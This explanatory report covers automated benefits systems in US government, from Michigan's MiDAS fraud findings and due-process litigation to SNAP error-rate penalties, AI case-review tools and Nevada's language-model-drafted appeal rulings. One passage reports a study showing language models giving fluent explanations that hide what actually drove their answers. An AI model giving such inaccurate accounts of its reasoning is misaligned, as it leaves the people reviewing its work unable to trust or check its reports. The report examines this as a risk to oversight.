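Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency itself in state court under Michigan's constitution, so qualified immunity for individual officials was not an issue. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people can recover money from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. The ordinary appeals process could correct a determination, but it could not compensate someone for losing property without a fair procedure.

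The three dissenting justices would have denied damages. Two of them argued that only the legislature can create a right to sue for money. The majority decided only that the claimants could recover damages if they proved their case. Three months later, the state agreed to the $20 million settlement. An earlier ruling in the case had given people six months to sue after they first lost money, which is why the settlement's cut-off date was March 2015.

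A timely appeal did not stop the agency from taking Bauserman's tax refund. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910, and he protested through its website. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his refund. In September it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits all along and returned the money. The federal judges in 2023 relied on the layers of appeal that came before any loss, but Bauserman lost his refund while his protest was still unanswered.

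### How many errors appeals caught

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period that had gone through appeals and 62,784 that nobody had appealed, an appeal rate of 7.3%.

If judges upheld only 8% of the 4,955 appealed findings, the share the Auditor General reported, they rejected about 4,560, or 6.7% of all findings. A manager who took the lack of an appeal as agreement would have concluded that 93% of the findings were sound. The later review reversed another 43,928, which brings the share of unsupported findings to about 72%. Appeals overturned roughly 9% of the unsupported findings, and would have overturned only 10% even if every appeal had succeeded.

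In Michigan, 92% of appealed findings were reversed, compared with 70% of unappealed ones, so the appealed cases made the agency look only somewhat worse than it was. A high success rate on appeal, like Tennessee's 84%, should therefore prompt an agency to check cases that nobody appealed. A random sample of 100 unappealed findings in Michigan would have put the reversal rate within about nine points of the true 70%.

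Judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that they reviewed in the year to September 2016. The agency also explained this record by saying that people often bring facts to a hearing that it has not seen. But in a fraud case, it should have gathered those facts before accusing anyone. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told the agency that it had to investigate fully and give the person a chance to rebut the allegation before every fraud finding, and that an automated system could not make the determination. The agency's director replied that she could find no such limit in the federal rules.

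The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied disability benefits, argued that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, and that fairness and accuracy depend on how managers run the whole system. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) applies his argument to call centres. Michigan's figures strongly support Mashaw's argument, although MiDAS was an extreme case and appeals at a better-run agency might catch more errors.

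### Why so few people appealed

Some people had no grounds to appeal, since the agency upheld 30% of the uncontested findings. Many others never saw a notice, because the agency had sent it to a dormant online account or an old address. Thousands of letters came back, and Batchelder wrote that the agency did not follow up. In Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused*, David Vela said the agency had used the wrong address and then treated his silence as a default. It demanded more than $25,000 from him and garnished his wages, and he worked 12-hour days to cope.

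The Supreme Court ruled in *Jones v. Flowers* (2006) that when a certified letter about a tax sale comes back undelivered, the government must take reasonable further steps to reach the owner. The Sixth Circuit acknowledged in 2023 that this precedent helped the claimants, but found no evidence that the two supervisors were responsible for deliveries. The court also defended the unemployment agency's emails, which told people only to check their accounts, by comparing them to the vague emails a clinic sends to protect a patient's privacy. The comparison is weak because a patient usually expects news from the clinic, while someone who stopped claiming benefits a year earlier doesn't expect any from the agency.

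Unseen notices do not explain every case. The district court found that Kristen Mendyk had checked her online account regularly from January 2014, and that someone had often logged in to Khadija Cole's. Even a claimant who opened the questionnaire could easily misunderstand it, because the word "fraud" did not appear on it. It asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, none of which was that she had qualified for them. Choosing "I needed the money" or answering that someone else had filed or certified the claim led to a fraud finding. Four other answers led to a finding that the agency had overpaid her by mistake. Only "Other" took her out of the automatic process, and according to Batchelder the software ignored any written explanation unless she chose that answer.

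The deadline for returning the form ran from the mailing date, so people lost some of that time while it was in the mail. The three determination documents then came in separate envelopes, and none mentioned the others. According to the complaint, staff told people who called after 30 days that they could no longer appeal, even if they still could because they had never received notice. The state's auditors found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to its help line.

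Few people could get a lawyer to help them challenge a wrong decision. *Goldberg* does not require the government to pay for one, and a dispute over a few hundred dollars seldom covers a private lawyer's fee. Yet appealing a decision made by software can take expert help. In Arkansas, the recipients' lawyer worked out how the care formula functioned. In Michigan, Batchelder wrote, people arrived at hearings without knowing what evidence they had to answer, because the agency's file was in MiDAS, where they could not see it. The agency later began sending its reasons privately to the judges, and when some judges objected, it took those judges off fraud appeals.

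### What a usable notice contains

A notice that says only "You concealed earnings" gives the laid-off worker nothing to check. She could spot the mistake immediately if the notice explained that the agency had divided her $6,000 in quarterly wages by 13 and assumed she earned $461.54 in each of the eight weeks for which she reported no pay. She would also know what evidence to send, such as a letter from her employer confirming her last day.

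Every notice should state the decision, the sum at stake, the facts behind the decision and the source of each, the specific rule, and the calculation. It should also say when the decision will affect the recipient's money, how to appeal, including after the deadline, and how recipients can get their file. What else the notice should include depends on the software.

| What contributed | What the notice should add | What the person can do with it |
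|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Each figure the software used and how it combined them | Correct a figure, or argue that the agency has misread the rule |
| A risk score | That a score prompted the check, which of her data it used, and what the investigator then found | Correct the data, and contest the investigator's findings |
| A language model | Which documents it read, which passages mattered, what it produced, and who made the decision | Compare the passages with her own copies and point out anything missing or misread |

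A risk score can justify reviewing a case, but not deciding it. If an agency worries that explaining the score would help people cheat, it could withhold the formula and the cut-off but still tell people which facts about them it used, so that they can correct errors such as a wrong address or someone else's wages recorded as theirs.

A language model poses a different problem because it can give a plausible explanation for any recommendation, whether or not that explanation describes what led to it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to pick the first option on new questions, and they justified their wrong answers with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Today's models are far more capable, but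 a fluent explanation from one is still not proof of how it reached its answer.

People also invent reasons after the fact, so courts test stated reasons against the evidence. An agency can test a model's reasons the same way, by checking whether the quoted payslip exists and supports the conclusion. It can also keep the software version it used and rerun the case with the disputed fact changed. If removing the wrong wage figure doesn't change the recommendation, something else was driving it, regardless of the written explanation.

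### When nobody answers the phone

An agency can also deny people benefits without deciding whether they are eligible. Missouri required SNAP applicants to phone for an interview and denied their applications if they had not completed one within 30 days. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the call centres were so congested that these denials violated due process and SNAP's rules. One plaintiff had called ten times in three days. Nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview.

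Daw and colleagues believe this was the first time a court had found that an operational system, in this case a call centre, violated due process. The problem was the phone lines rather than a faulty formula that Missouri could remove. Federal rules specify when the interview must take place but not how easy it must be to get one, so the state had to fix the lines without a standard to meet.

Daw and colleagues used call records from the lawsuit to model what was happening. In their model the calls arriving each day are the sum of three groups:

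total calls = new applicants + people renewing + people calling back

One of the four call centres received about 2,930 calls on a typical day. Its 52 staff worked nine-hour days and averaged 22 minutes a call, so they could answer about 1,280. Callers who got through had waited nearly two hours. Yet Daw and colleagues estimate that only about 620 calls came from new applicants, half of what the staff could answer. Renewals added to the load, but many of the other calls came from people who had hung up earlier or needed to call again about a document.

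Federal guidance on staffing SNAP call centres mentions the standard Erlang-A formula, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back. For this centre, the formula gives 125 staff to bring the average wait below a minute, while the model with repeat callers gives 194. At a larger centre the two methods gave 203 and 217, and at another both gave 58.

Missouri thought it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. Daw and colleagues estimate that it could do this with no extra staff if calls were 75% shorter, or with 50 more staff if calls were half as long. These figures are rough because the records did not show how many people called back, so the researchers had to assume a range. A 75% cut would leave less than six minutes per call, which is very little time to go through a household's income. Software that handled simple questions or document requests could take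 calls out of the queue without shortening the interviews.

Appeals, like interviews, are weakened when people can't get through by phone. In Michigan, the 30 days to contest a fraud finding kept running while people waited for someone to answer.

### Nevada: a language model drafts the ruling

In summer 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency had more than 10,000 appeals outstanding, about 1,500 of them left over from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The agency's chief information officer told Route Fifty (*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, 2025) that it could not clear the backlog just by hiring, because few people know the law well enough to act as referees, the officials who hear these appeals. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google.

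In Nevada's unemployment appeals, a referee still holds the hearing. The software then reads the transcript and documents, checks them against the law, and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026) reports that the contract requires at least 90% of the software's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the software sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to take in all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults had been fixed but that training the system was taking much longer than expected.

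*Transforming Public Service* (2025), a September 2025 award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reported that the tool had cut the time taken to decide appeals by up to 75% and improved consistency. Six months later the tool was still weeks away from use on live appeals, so these figures cannot describe what happened to real claimants. The entry also credits the Department of Justice with validating the agency's speed, although the Department of Labor sets the federal standards for unemployment appeals.

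With AI, writing a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes, about five for the software and 10 to 30 for the referee's review. Without AI, it takes ten minutes to several hours. AI could therefore make complicated appeals much faster but simple ones slower.

State senator Dina Neal objected that people cannot refuse to have their appeals go through Google's system. Agencies do not usually need consent for how they prepare paperwork, so the stronger complaint is that claimants may not know about the software. Someone who does not know that a model summarised her hearing has no reason to check whether the summary left out a document. Another senator, Skip Daly, worried about referees: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll applied the *Mathews* factors and argued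 that people who have lost both a job and their benefits have a great deal at stake, and that a hurried referee is a poor safeguard against the model's errors.

At exactly 90% accuracy, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts, and only the referee could catch them before the rulings went out. Nevada's referees are better placed to notice mistakes than the Los Angeles caseworkers were, because they have heard the witnesses themselves. It would also help if they recorded their own conclusions before seeing the draft, which is one of the measures Green mentions. Otherwise a referee could sign reasons that neither she nor the model had used to decide the case, even though *Goldberg* entitles people to a decision by someone who has weighed the evidence.

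The agency has since begun using the technology in its appeals process, according to News From The States. Neal's earlier bill to expand state oversight of AI failed, and lawmakers will consider a new proposal in the session that begins on 1 February 2027.

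## Why are states using AI to check food aid, and does it work?

Several states are using or buying AI to check SNAP cases, mainly because a 2025 federal law will charge states with high payment error rates for part of the benefits they issue. Catching a mistake before payment also spares the claimant an appeal. Michigan's tool reads case files, and Nevada's ranks cases by risk. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a correct case, and Nevada's published results don't include that figure either. The best evidence that AI checks could save money is a simulation that assumes the AI's accuracy rather than measuring it.

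### The bill that states face

H.R. 1, a tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025, makes a state pay part of its SNAP benefits from October 2027 if its payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026) sets out the error-rate bands. The last column below applies them to Maryland, which expected to issue $1.6 billion in benefits in 2026, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle.

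| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Maryland's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | $80 million |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | $160 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $240 million |

Maryland's payment error rate was 13.64% in fiscal 2024, which would put it in the top band. The law also raises the state's share of running costs from $115 million to $172.5 million, bringing the total extra cost to just under $300 million a year. The rate fell to 13.08% in fiscal 2025, but the extra cost stayed the same because Maryland saves nothing until the rate drops below 10%. Each step down to a lower band saves $80 million. Cutting the rate from 6.00% to 5.99% would remove only $160,000 in payment errors but save the state $80 million.

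The first bill depends on the lower of a state's error rates for fiscal 2025 and 2026, and later bills on the rate from three years earlier. These rates all come from samples of about 1,000 cases a year. If a state matched the national figures for fiscal 2023, 16% of its households would receive a wrong amount and its error rate would be 11.68%. Even if every error were the same size, chance alone could move that state's measured rate by about 1.7 points either way. The middle bands are only two points wide, so a state could improve and still owe more. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that this sampling error will make bills swing considerably from year to year.

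The law also gives states with very high error rates more time to pay. A state at 13.33% or more in fiscal 2025 does not start paying until October 2028, and one at that level in fiscal 2026 can wait until October 2029. Alaska, Delaware, Georgia, Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon and the District of Columbia qualified for the first delay, according to OPB. Maryland missed it by a quarter of a percentage point, and about $4 million more in payment errors would have delayed its bill of up to $240 million by a year.

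Congress may delay the charges for all states. On 6 December 2026 the leaders of both agriculture committees released a farm bill that would postpone them by two years, until October 2029. Republicans had offered one year but agreed to two after November's elections (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*). Both chambers and the president still have to approve the bill, and Senate leaders are considering attaching it to a funding package that Congress must pass by 11 December (Henderson, 2026, *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*). The conservative House Freedom Caucus opposes the delay (Times Republican, 2026, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*).

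Turman (2026) argues in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the prospect of paying is already making states more careful and that Congress should keep the date. The national error rate fell from 10.93% in fiscal 2024 to 10.62% in 2025, but fiscal 2025 ended less than three months after the law passed. Kansas is better evidence for Turman's view. The Kansas Department for Children and Families reported a rate of 9.25% for fiscal 2025, which would cost the state $41 million, and 6.13% for part of fiscal 2026, which would cost half that. The 2026 figure is based on about 92 reviews a month, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

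Maryland made most of its improvement before the law existed. Its payment error rate was 35.56% in fiscal 2022. In *Maryland Delivers Nation-Leading Turnaround in SNAP Payment Accuracy* (2026), the Maryland Department of Human Services attributes the improvement to nearly 200 new caseworkers and supervisors, better training, simpler forms and analysis of high-risk cases. Vacancies fell from 19.4% of posts to 4.28%. Nobody has separated the effects of these measures, but an agency considering AI could compare the price with the cost of filling empty posts.

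### What Michigan, Nevada, West Virginia and Florida have bought

All the tools support pre-authorisation review (a second check of a case before the agency pays) or a similar check of existing cases. Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), combines AI with fixed rules to review a case line by line and flag apparent errors and inconsistencies for staff. The state's health department says MiCARA runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for language models and other kinds of machine learning, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A separate tool reads scanned payslips and enters the figures, which staff can check.

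David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the agency could check only a small number of cases by hand but would now be able to scan "every single case" before paying. It had done 17,500 reviews in three months. He also said the tool had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) links that sum to all 17,500 reviews, or $8.57 each. But *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (Michigan Public, 2026) links it to about 1,500 case reads, or $100 each. Both could be right if MiCARA flagged about 1,500 of the 17,500 cases, though neither article reports this.

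By a rough calculation, $150,000 in potential errors would be a low total for 17,500 typical households but a high one for 1,500. Michigan issues more than $3.2 billion a year to about 1.4 million people, or about $380 a month for a household of two. At the state's error rate of 9.89%, the average household's error is about $38 a month. Reviewers should therefore expect about $660,000 in errors in a month's benefits for 17,500 households and about $57,000 for 1,500. If they checked only 1,500, the $150,000 would suggest that the tool is good at finding cases with errors. Knezek did not say how many of the potential errors staff confirmed, or whether the state had been about to pay too much or too little.

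Michigan's error rate rose from 9.53% to 9.89% in fiscal 2025, but that year ended before the three months Knezek described. The first official rate that could reflect MiCARA's work, for fiscal 2026, is due in mid-2027. Even then, it will be hard to attribute a lower rate to MiCARA, because the state is spending $37.5 million on reducing errors, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. At 9.89%, Michigan would pay 10% of benefits, or more than $320 million a year. Knezek's worst case of $481 million, reported by Bridge Michigan, is the 15% share. The first bill uses the better of two years' error rates, so Michigan could not owe that much until the second bill.

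Nevada uses a risk score from SAS, one of the contractors on MiDAS. Each month the software estimates how likely each determination is to be wrong, and staff start with the cases that have the highest likelihood of error and the most money at stake. Nevada has spent about $1 million on the software. SAS reports that caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months.

The $130,000 is small next to Nevada's goal. SAS puts the state's possible penalty at $52 million, which implies benefits of about $1.04 billion a year if that is the 5% share. The $130,000 would then be about 0.15% of a month's benefits. A state official hoped that the scores and a second project, which continually checks people's income, could cut the error rate by up to two percentage points. That would take about $1.7 million in corrections a month, 13 times what staff had found so far. Two months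 is early to judge, and SAS expects its model to improve with more data.

More data will help only if it comes from the right cases. Rotterdam's welfare score went wrong partly because it was trained on people the city had chosen to investigate. SNAP's quality reviewers pick cases at random, so a model trained on their findings avoids that problem. If Nevada retrains its model mainly on cases its score flagged for staff, the model will learn little about errors in the cases that weren't flagged.

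West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida has budgeted $4 million for machine learning to reduce its error rate. Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families* that Republican leaders added the money just before finalising the state budget.

### Questions about errors, and the answers so far

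In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, asked the state for 13 sets of records about MiCARA. The ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) seeks test results, known mistakes and error rates for applicants who speak limited English or have incomplete documents. The group also asked whether USDA approved the tool in advance, as federal guidance requires for machine learning that helps assess SNAP cases.

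The group also wants to know whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. A worker who sees only a warning has to search the case or trust the software.

Michigan's main answer is that an eligibility specialist makes every decision. A spokesperson, Erin Stover, told States Newsroom that the department protects applicants' data, does not use public-facing generative AI, and tells applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes". Few applicants would guess from that phrase that a language model might read their documents. None of these answers includes the false positive rate, the share of correct cases that MiCARA flags.

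In Florida, Representative Maxwell Frost and six other members of Congress wrote in August that they understood the state's need to act but objected to spending $4 million on what they called "new and relatively unproven technology". In response to similar concerns, Nevada has said that its system has not led to wrongful denials or delayed benefits. To confirm this, the state would have to check the denials that followed a high score, including those that nobody appealed.

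### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Knezek told the senators that the tool could target cases likely to contain payment errors and those "most likely for fraud". These are very different tasks for software because fraud is much rarer than error, and a problem's base rate, or how common it is, strongly affects what share of flags are correct.

Suppose 100,000 people claim benefits and 1% of them commit fraud. A detector that catches 90% of those who commit fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest people would flag 900 guilty people and 4,950 honest ones. Although the detector sounds accurate, about five in six of the people it flags would have done nothing wrong.

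If the same detector looked for payment errors, which affected 16% of households in fiscal 2023, the result would be much better.

| | Looking for fraud | Looking for payment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 100,000 cases with the problem | 1% | 16% |
| Cases with the problem | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Correct flags (90% caught) | 900 | 14,400 |
| Wrong flags (5% of the rest) | 4,950 | 4,200 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 77% |

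The 1% is illustrative because nobody has a firm figure for fraud by recipients. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that low fraud rates also leave programmers with too little data to build good detectors, so real tools may do worse than this one. A state that describes MiCARA's flags as likely errors could be right about most of them. If it treated the same flags as signs of fraud, it would accuse thousands of people over their own or a caseworker's mistakes, as Michigan did with MiDAS.

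### A simulation of AI flags and risk scores

In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated three ways to choose what reviewers check before payment, using USDA's quality control records for the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. The study trained a risk model on records from fiscal 2022 and 2023 and tested the three methods on records from fiscal 2024.

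In the risk-score method, the model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Reviewers work down the list and check chosen parts of each case, such as earned income or rent. They cannot see from the score what is wrong, so they spend 10 minutes on each part and have a 50% chance of finding and correcting any errors in it.

In the AI method, a language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags specific discrepancies. Reviewers need five minutes for each flag and correct 80% of the real errors they look at. In the combined method, reviewers check the flagged cases first and then search the unflagged ones, starting with the riskiest cases in each group.

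The study took the errors that quality reviewers had recorded, assumed that AI would flag 80% of the kinds visible in the paperwork, and added enough false flags that 80% of all flags were right. It did not run a language model on any case file.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions started with an error rate of 6% or more. Combined review brought 26 of them below that threshold, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. In the 25 where both combined review and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone took a median of about seven times as much staff time. In almost every case, review cost far less than even the lowest share of benefits the state would otherwise have to pay.

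AI flags alone were not enough in some places because they can't detect information missing from the file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, for example, the file has no payslip to contradict her form. In Massachusetts, there were too few flagged cases to bring the error rate down to 6%. In California, the flags were enough to reach 6%, and took about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed. Chohlas-Wood estimated that AI alone could bring between 14 and 27 jurisdictions under 6%, depending on which kinds of error it was assumed to detect. Risk scores can help with hidden income by identifying households that resemble others that left something out, but a reviewer still has to find the income.

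The ratio of seven also depends on how well people do without AI. If ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, risk scores alone would cost 2.8 times as much as combined review. If ordinary checks took five minutes, the ratio would be 3.5. Combined review stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions under every assumption the study tested, including one where the risk model perfectly identified which cases contained an error.

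Chohlas-Wood did not test what happens if fewer than 80% of flags are right. The study's own figures allow a rough estimate. If *p* is the share of flags that are right and *q* is the share of ordinary checks where there is an error to find, the average time to correct one error is:

flags: 5 ÷ (0.8 × *p*) minutes

ordinary checks: 10 ÷ (0.5 × *q*) minutes

If 80% of flags are right, reviewing flags takes about 8 minutes per error corrected. Ordinary checks take 100 minutes per error if one in five has an error to find. The two methods take the same time when *p*, the share of flags that are right, is about 0.31 × *q*, the share of ordinary checks with an error to find. In this example, flags save time until only about 6% of them are right. The estimate leaves out the size of the errors, but it suggests that a much less accurate detector would still save time.

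In this example, flags that were right only 15% of the time would still save the state money, even though most of the flagged families would have nothing wrong with their cases. The simulation counts reviewers' time but not delays to applicants or extra requests for documents, and Chohlas-Wood says real trials should measure both. It also leaves out the cost of building the system and the time caseworkers spend fixing the errors reviewers find.

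The study's estimate of how many states would escape the charges is optimistic for all three methods. The public records it uses exclude households that turned out to be ineligible, so most states start a few points below their official rates and need smaller reductions. For risk scores and combined review, the study also picks the best set of checks for each state with hindsight. Its comparison of the methods is probably more reliable.

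A state can choose which cases to review without using AI. Chohlas-Wood cites one state that expected to cut its error rate by about a quarter by selecting cases with three simple rules. Its reviewers needed less than five minutes to check the income in each case.

### How refusing people can lower the error rate

H.R. 1 bases states' share of food aid costs on their payment error rate, which doesn't count people wrongly refused aid. State reviewers also check whether refusals and case closures were correct, as the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services tells recipients in *Food Assistance Program Quality Control Reviews*, but the new cost-sharing formula doesn't include those findings.

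Suppose a state pays 100,000 households $300 each a month, or $30 million in total. Among the 20,000 households whose hours and pay keep changing, errors amount to 35% of benefits, or $2.1 million. Among the other 80,000, they amount to 3.75%, or $0.9 million. Errors total $3 million, or 10% of all benefits, and the state owes 15% of its benefit costs.

The state now uses software to find the 20,000 difficult cases and asks each household for more proof. Half miss the deadline and lose their benefits, though 9,000 of these 10,000 households were eligible. The remaining cases are no more accurate than before, but the state now pays out $27 million a month, of which $1.95 million is wrong, so its error rate is 7.2%. Its yearly bill falls from $54 million to $16.2 million.

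The separate check on refusals might not catch this. Reviewers count a refusal as proper even when the applicant could not reach a caseworker for the interview, and they could treat a missed request for documents the same way.

No published evidence shows a state using AI in this way, and the tools could just as well help families. A reviewer who sees that a caseworker overlooked a rent receipt can raise a family's benefit, and software that reads a payslip correctly can spare the family a request for another. But risk scores flag households with changing pay or complicated circumstances, who may find it hardest to produce more documents. AI also makes it easier to question every case. Before MiCARA, Michigan could check only a small number of files before paying, which limited how many families it could ask for more proof.

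People are losing SNAP quickly. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), which opposes H.R. 1, counts 5.7 million fewer recipients, including 2 million children, according to the Times Republican. Much of the drop is a direct effect of the law, which also tightened work requirements and restricted who can qualify. But CBPP's *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) finds that the losses far exceed official forecasts and argues that children, older people and disabled people whom the new limits do not target are losing aid as well. Extra paperwork, staff shortages, fear of applying or states' efforts to lower their error rates could be the cause, but the totals do not show how much each contributes.

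Chohlas-Wood cites Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the cash welfare programme, as an older warning. States have long had to pay part of its cost. Over time they moved money away from it, and fewer eligible families received cash.

In one of its requests, the ACLU asks how many applications MiCARA has checked and how many of those ended in a grant, a refusal or a new calculation. The answers would help show how MiCARA's checks affect applicants in Michigan. If refusals are much more common among flagged cases than among similar cases that MiCARA did not check, the state would need to find out whether those families were ineligible or had only missed a letter.

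## Where are AI agents already acting in state and local government?

The tools that check food aid cases flag problems for a caseworker to act on. Most other AI systems that state and local agencies were using or testing by December 2026 either answer questions or prepare work that an employee must approve. Alaska has asked suppliers for agents that would complete transactions for residents, but it said only that it was considering them. Kansas, however, lets software decide some unemployment claims.

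The table places each system on a four-step scale. A system that answers questions gives information but changes nothing in a case. A system that prepares work for approval gathers facts, fills in forms or drafts a ruling, and a person must accept the result. A system that acts and reports completes a transaction and then tells a person. A system that decides makes the determination itself.

| System and status | Step on the scale | What it does unasked | What a person does | Results so far |
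|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's unemployment chatbot (live) | Answers questions | Searches the agency's website daily for new content | Staff handle individual claims | None |
| Ohio's policy search (in use) | Answers questions | Finds the relevant rules | Adjudicator decides the claim | Officials report less research time |
| SNAP Policy Navigator (pilot) | Answers questions | Looks up federal, state and county rules | Caseworker applies the answer | None |
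| Maryland's assistant for state workers (in development in March 2026) | Answers questions | Draws on a store of policy | Caseworker decides | None |
| Riverside County's interviews (pilot) | Prepares work | Fills in forms, flags gaps, tracks applications | Someone approves each application | None |
| Claim intake in Utah (live) and New Hampshire (apparently live) | Prepares work | Chooses follow-up questions, writes a summary | Adjudicator decides | Officials' hopes only |
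| Nevada's appeal rulings (in use) | Prepares work | Reads the record, drafts the ruling | Referee approves the ruling | Officials' claims of speed |
| Google's service in Missouri (preview) | Prepares work | Compares documents, flags mismatches | Employee decides | None |
| Alaska's myAlaska app (request to suppliers) | Acts and reports | Would complete transactions | Resident consents; staff could override | None |
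| Kansas's unemployment system (live) | Decides | Makes some determinations | Staff take cases that need judgement | Less downtime and shorter training; no error rate |

### Systems that answer questions

Michigan's unemployment agency, which ran MiDAS, announced a chatbot in July 2025. The agency says the chatbot answers general questions, and warns people not to enter a claim number or Social Security number (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2025). Ohio has a generative AI tool for staff. Adjudicators there used to search a 470-page manual and two state codes, and officials say the tool has cut the time this takes (StateTech, *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews*, 2026).

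The SNAP Policy Navigator does a similar job for food aid. Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, is developing it with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It draws on federal regulations, parts of state manuals and official policy directives (Levinson 2026, *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support*). The partners also plan tools to draft messages and help review documents (Government Technology, *Civic Tech Partnership to Help Govt. Caseworkers Use AI*). Up-to-date sources remove one cause of wrong answers, but the model can still choose the wrong rule or misapply it to a household.

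A system that only answers questions can still do harm. Ho and colleagues recount that New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. Someone who acts on bad advice receives no notice and has no decision to appeal.

Maryland's plans have shrunk since it announced them in November 2025. The Office of Governor Wes Moore promised an assistant running on Claude that would help residents apply for benefits, update their information and track their applications. Anthropic said caseworkers would also use Claude to check eligibility and verify documents, more than 150,000 of which the state processes by hand each month. The Diamondback (2025) noted that the announcement set no specific targets or timelines.

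By March 2026 Katie Savage, Maryland's information technology secretary, was describing a more modest role for Claude. She told The Banner that it "won't necessarily be used to process benefits directly" and would serve as a chatbot for state workers. The state had relaunched its benefits website without an AI assistant because, she said, there wasn't a comfort level with using one. The project also faced trouble because the Pentagon had just declared Anthropic, Claude's developer, a supply-chain risk, and the White House was preparing to ban the company's products across the federal government. Savage said the state would use another supplier if using Claude put it out of compliance.

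In a separate project, Maryland won $1.2 million to lead several states in building open-source AI that checks documents to verify whether people meet the new work requirements for SNAP and Medicaid, the Southern Maryland Chronicle reported. The grant pays for tests in sandboxes, and state policy forbids automated decisions without human input.

### Systems that interview people and prepare files

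Riverside County, California, is testing an agent that interviews families and fills in their benefit applications. Nava Labs, Benefit Navigator and the county's First 5 agency created the pilot. The agent also flags missing information, prepares applications for approval and monitors their progress, according to the Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications*. The team is evaluating the agent's accuracy and whether people oversee it properly, but the Hub reports no results.

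In New Hampshire, people claiming unemployment insurance have had to explain how they lost a job by choosing from drop-down boxes. The state's new Adjudication Assistant is designed to have Google's Gemini model ask them what happened, choose follow-up questions based on state law and policy, question the employer, and write a summary for the adjudicator who decides the claim. Richard Lavers, the agency's deputy commissioner, described the tool in Route Fifty's *New Hampshire's benefits program embraces AI amid modernization push* (2025) and expected to launch it within four months. A forum post, *The State of NH Is Now 'Powered by Gemini' API*, links to screenshots of a live portal, though this is thin evidence of a launch.

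Adjudicators in New Hampshire can open the exact questions and answers behind each summary, so they can catch one that distorts what the claimant said. It is harder for them to notice a question Gemini should have asked but didn't, and Lavers wants the model to ask as few questions as possible. A worker who quit over unpaid overtime may not know that the overtime matters to her claim, and if she doesn't mention it and Gemini doesn't ask, it won't be in the file. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, the adjudicators chose the topics.

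New Hampshire stops the model from learning once it goes live so that its behaviour stays predictable, according to The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net?*. Utah bought a similar Gemini system, and its supplier says adjudicators' feedback keeps improving it. Both choices create work for the agency, because a locked model becomes outdated when the law changes, and one that changes with feedback may drift from the version the agency tested.

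Novatio Solutions, which supplied Utah's AI assistant for adjudicating unemployment claims, says it took the system from concept to production in nine weeks. Its press release, *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), presents faster adjudication as already achieved. Patrick Frost, the state manager quoted in the release, was more careful, saying he believes the system "has the potential" to reduce follow-up calls to claimants.

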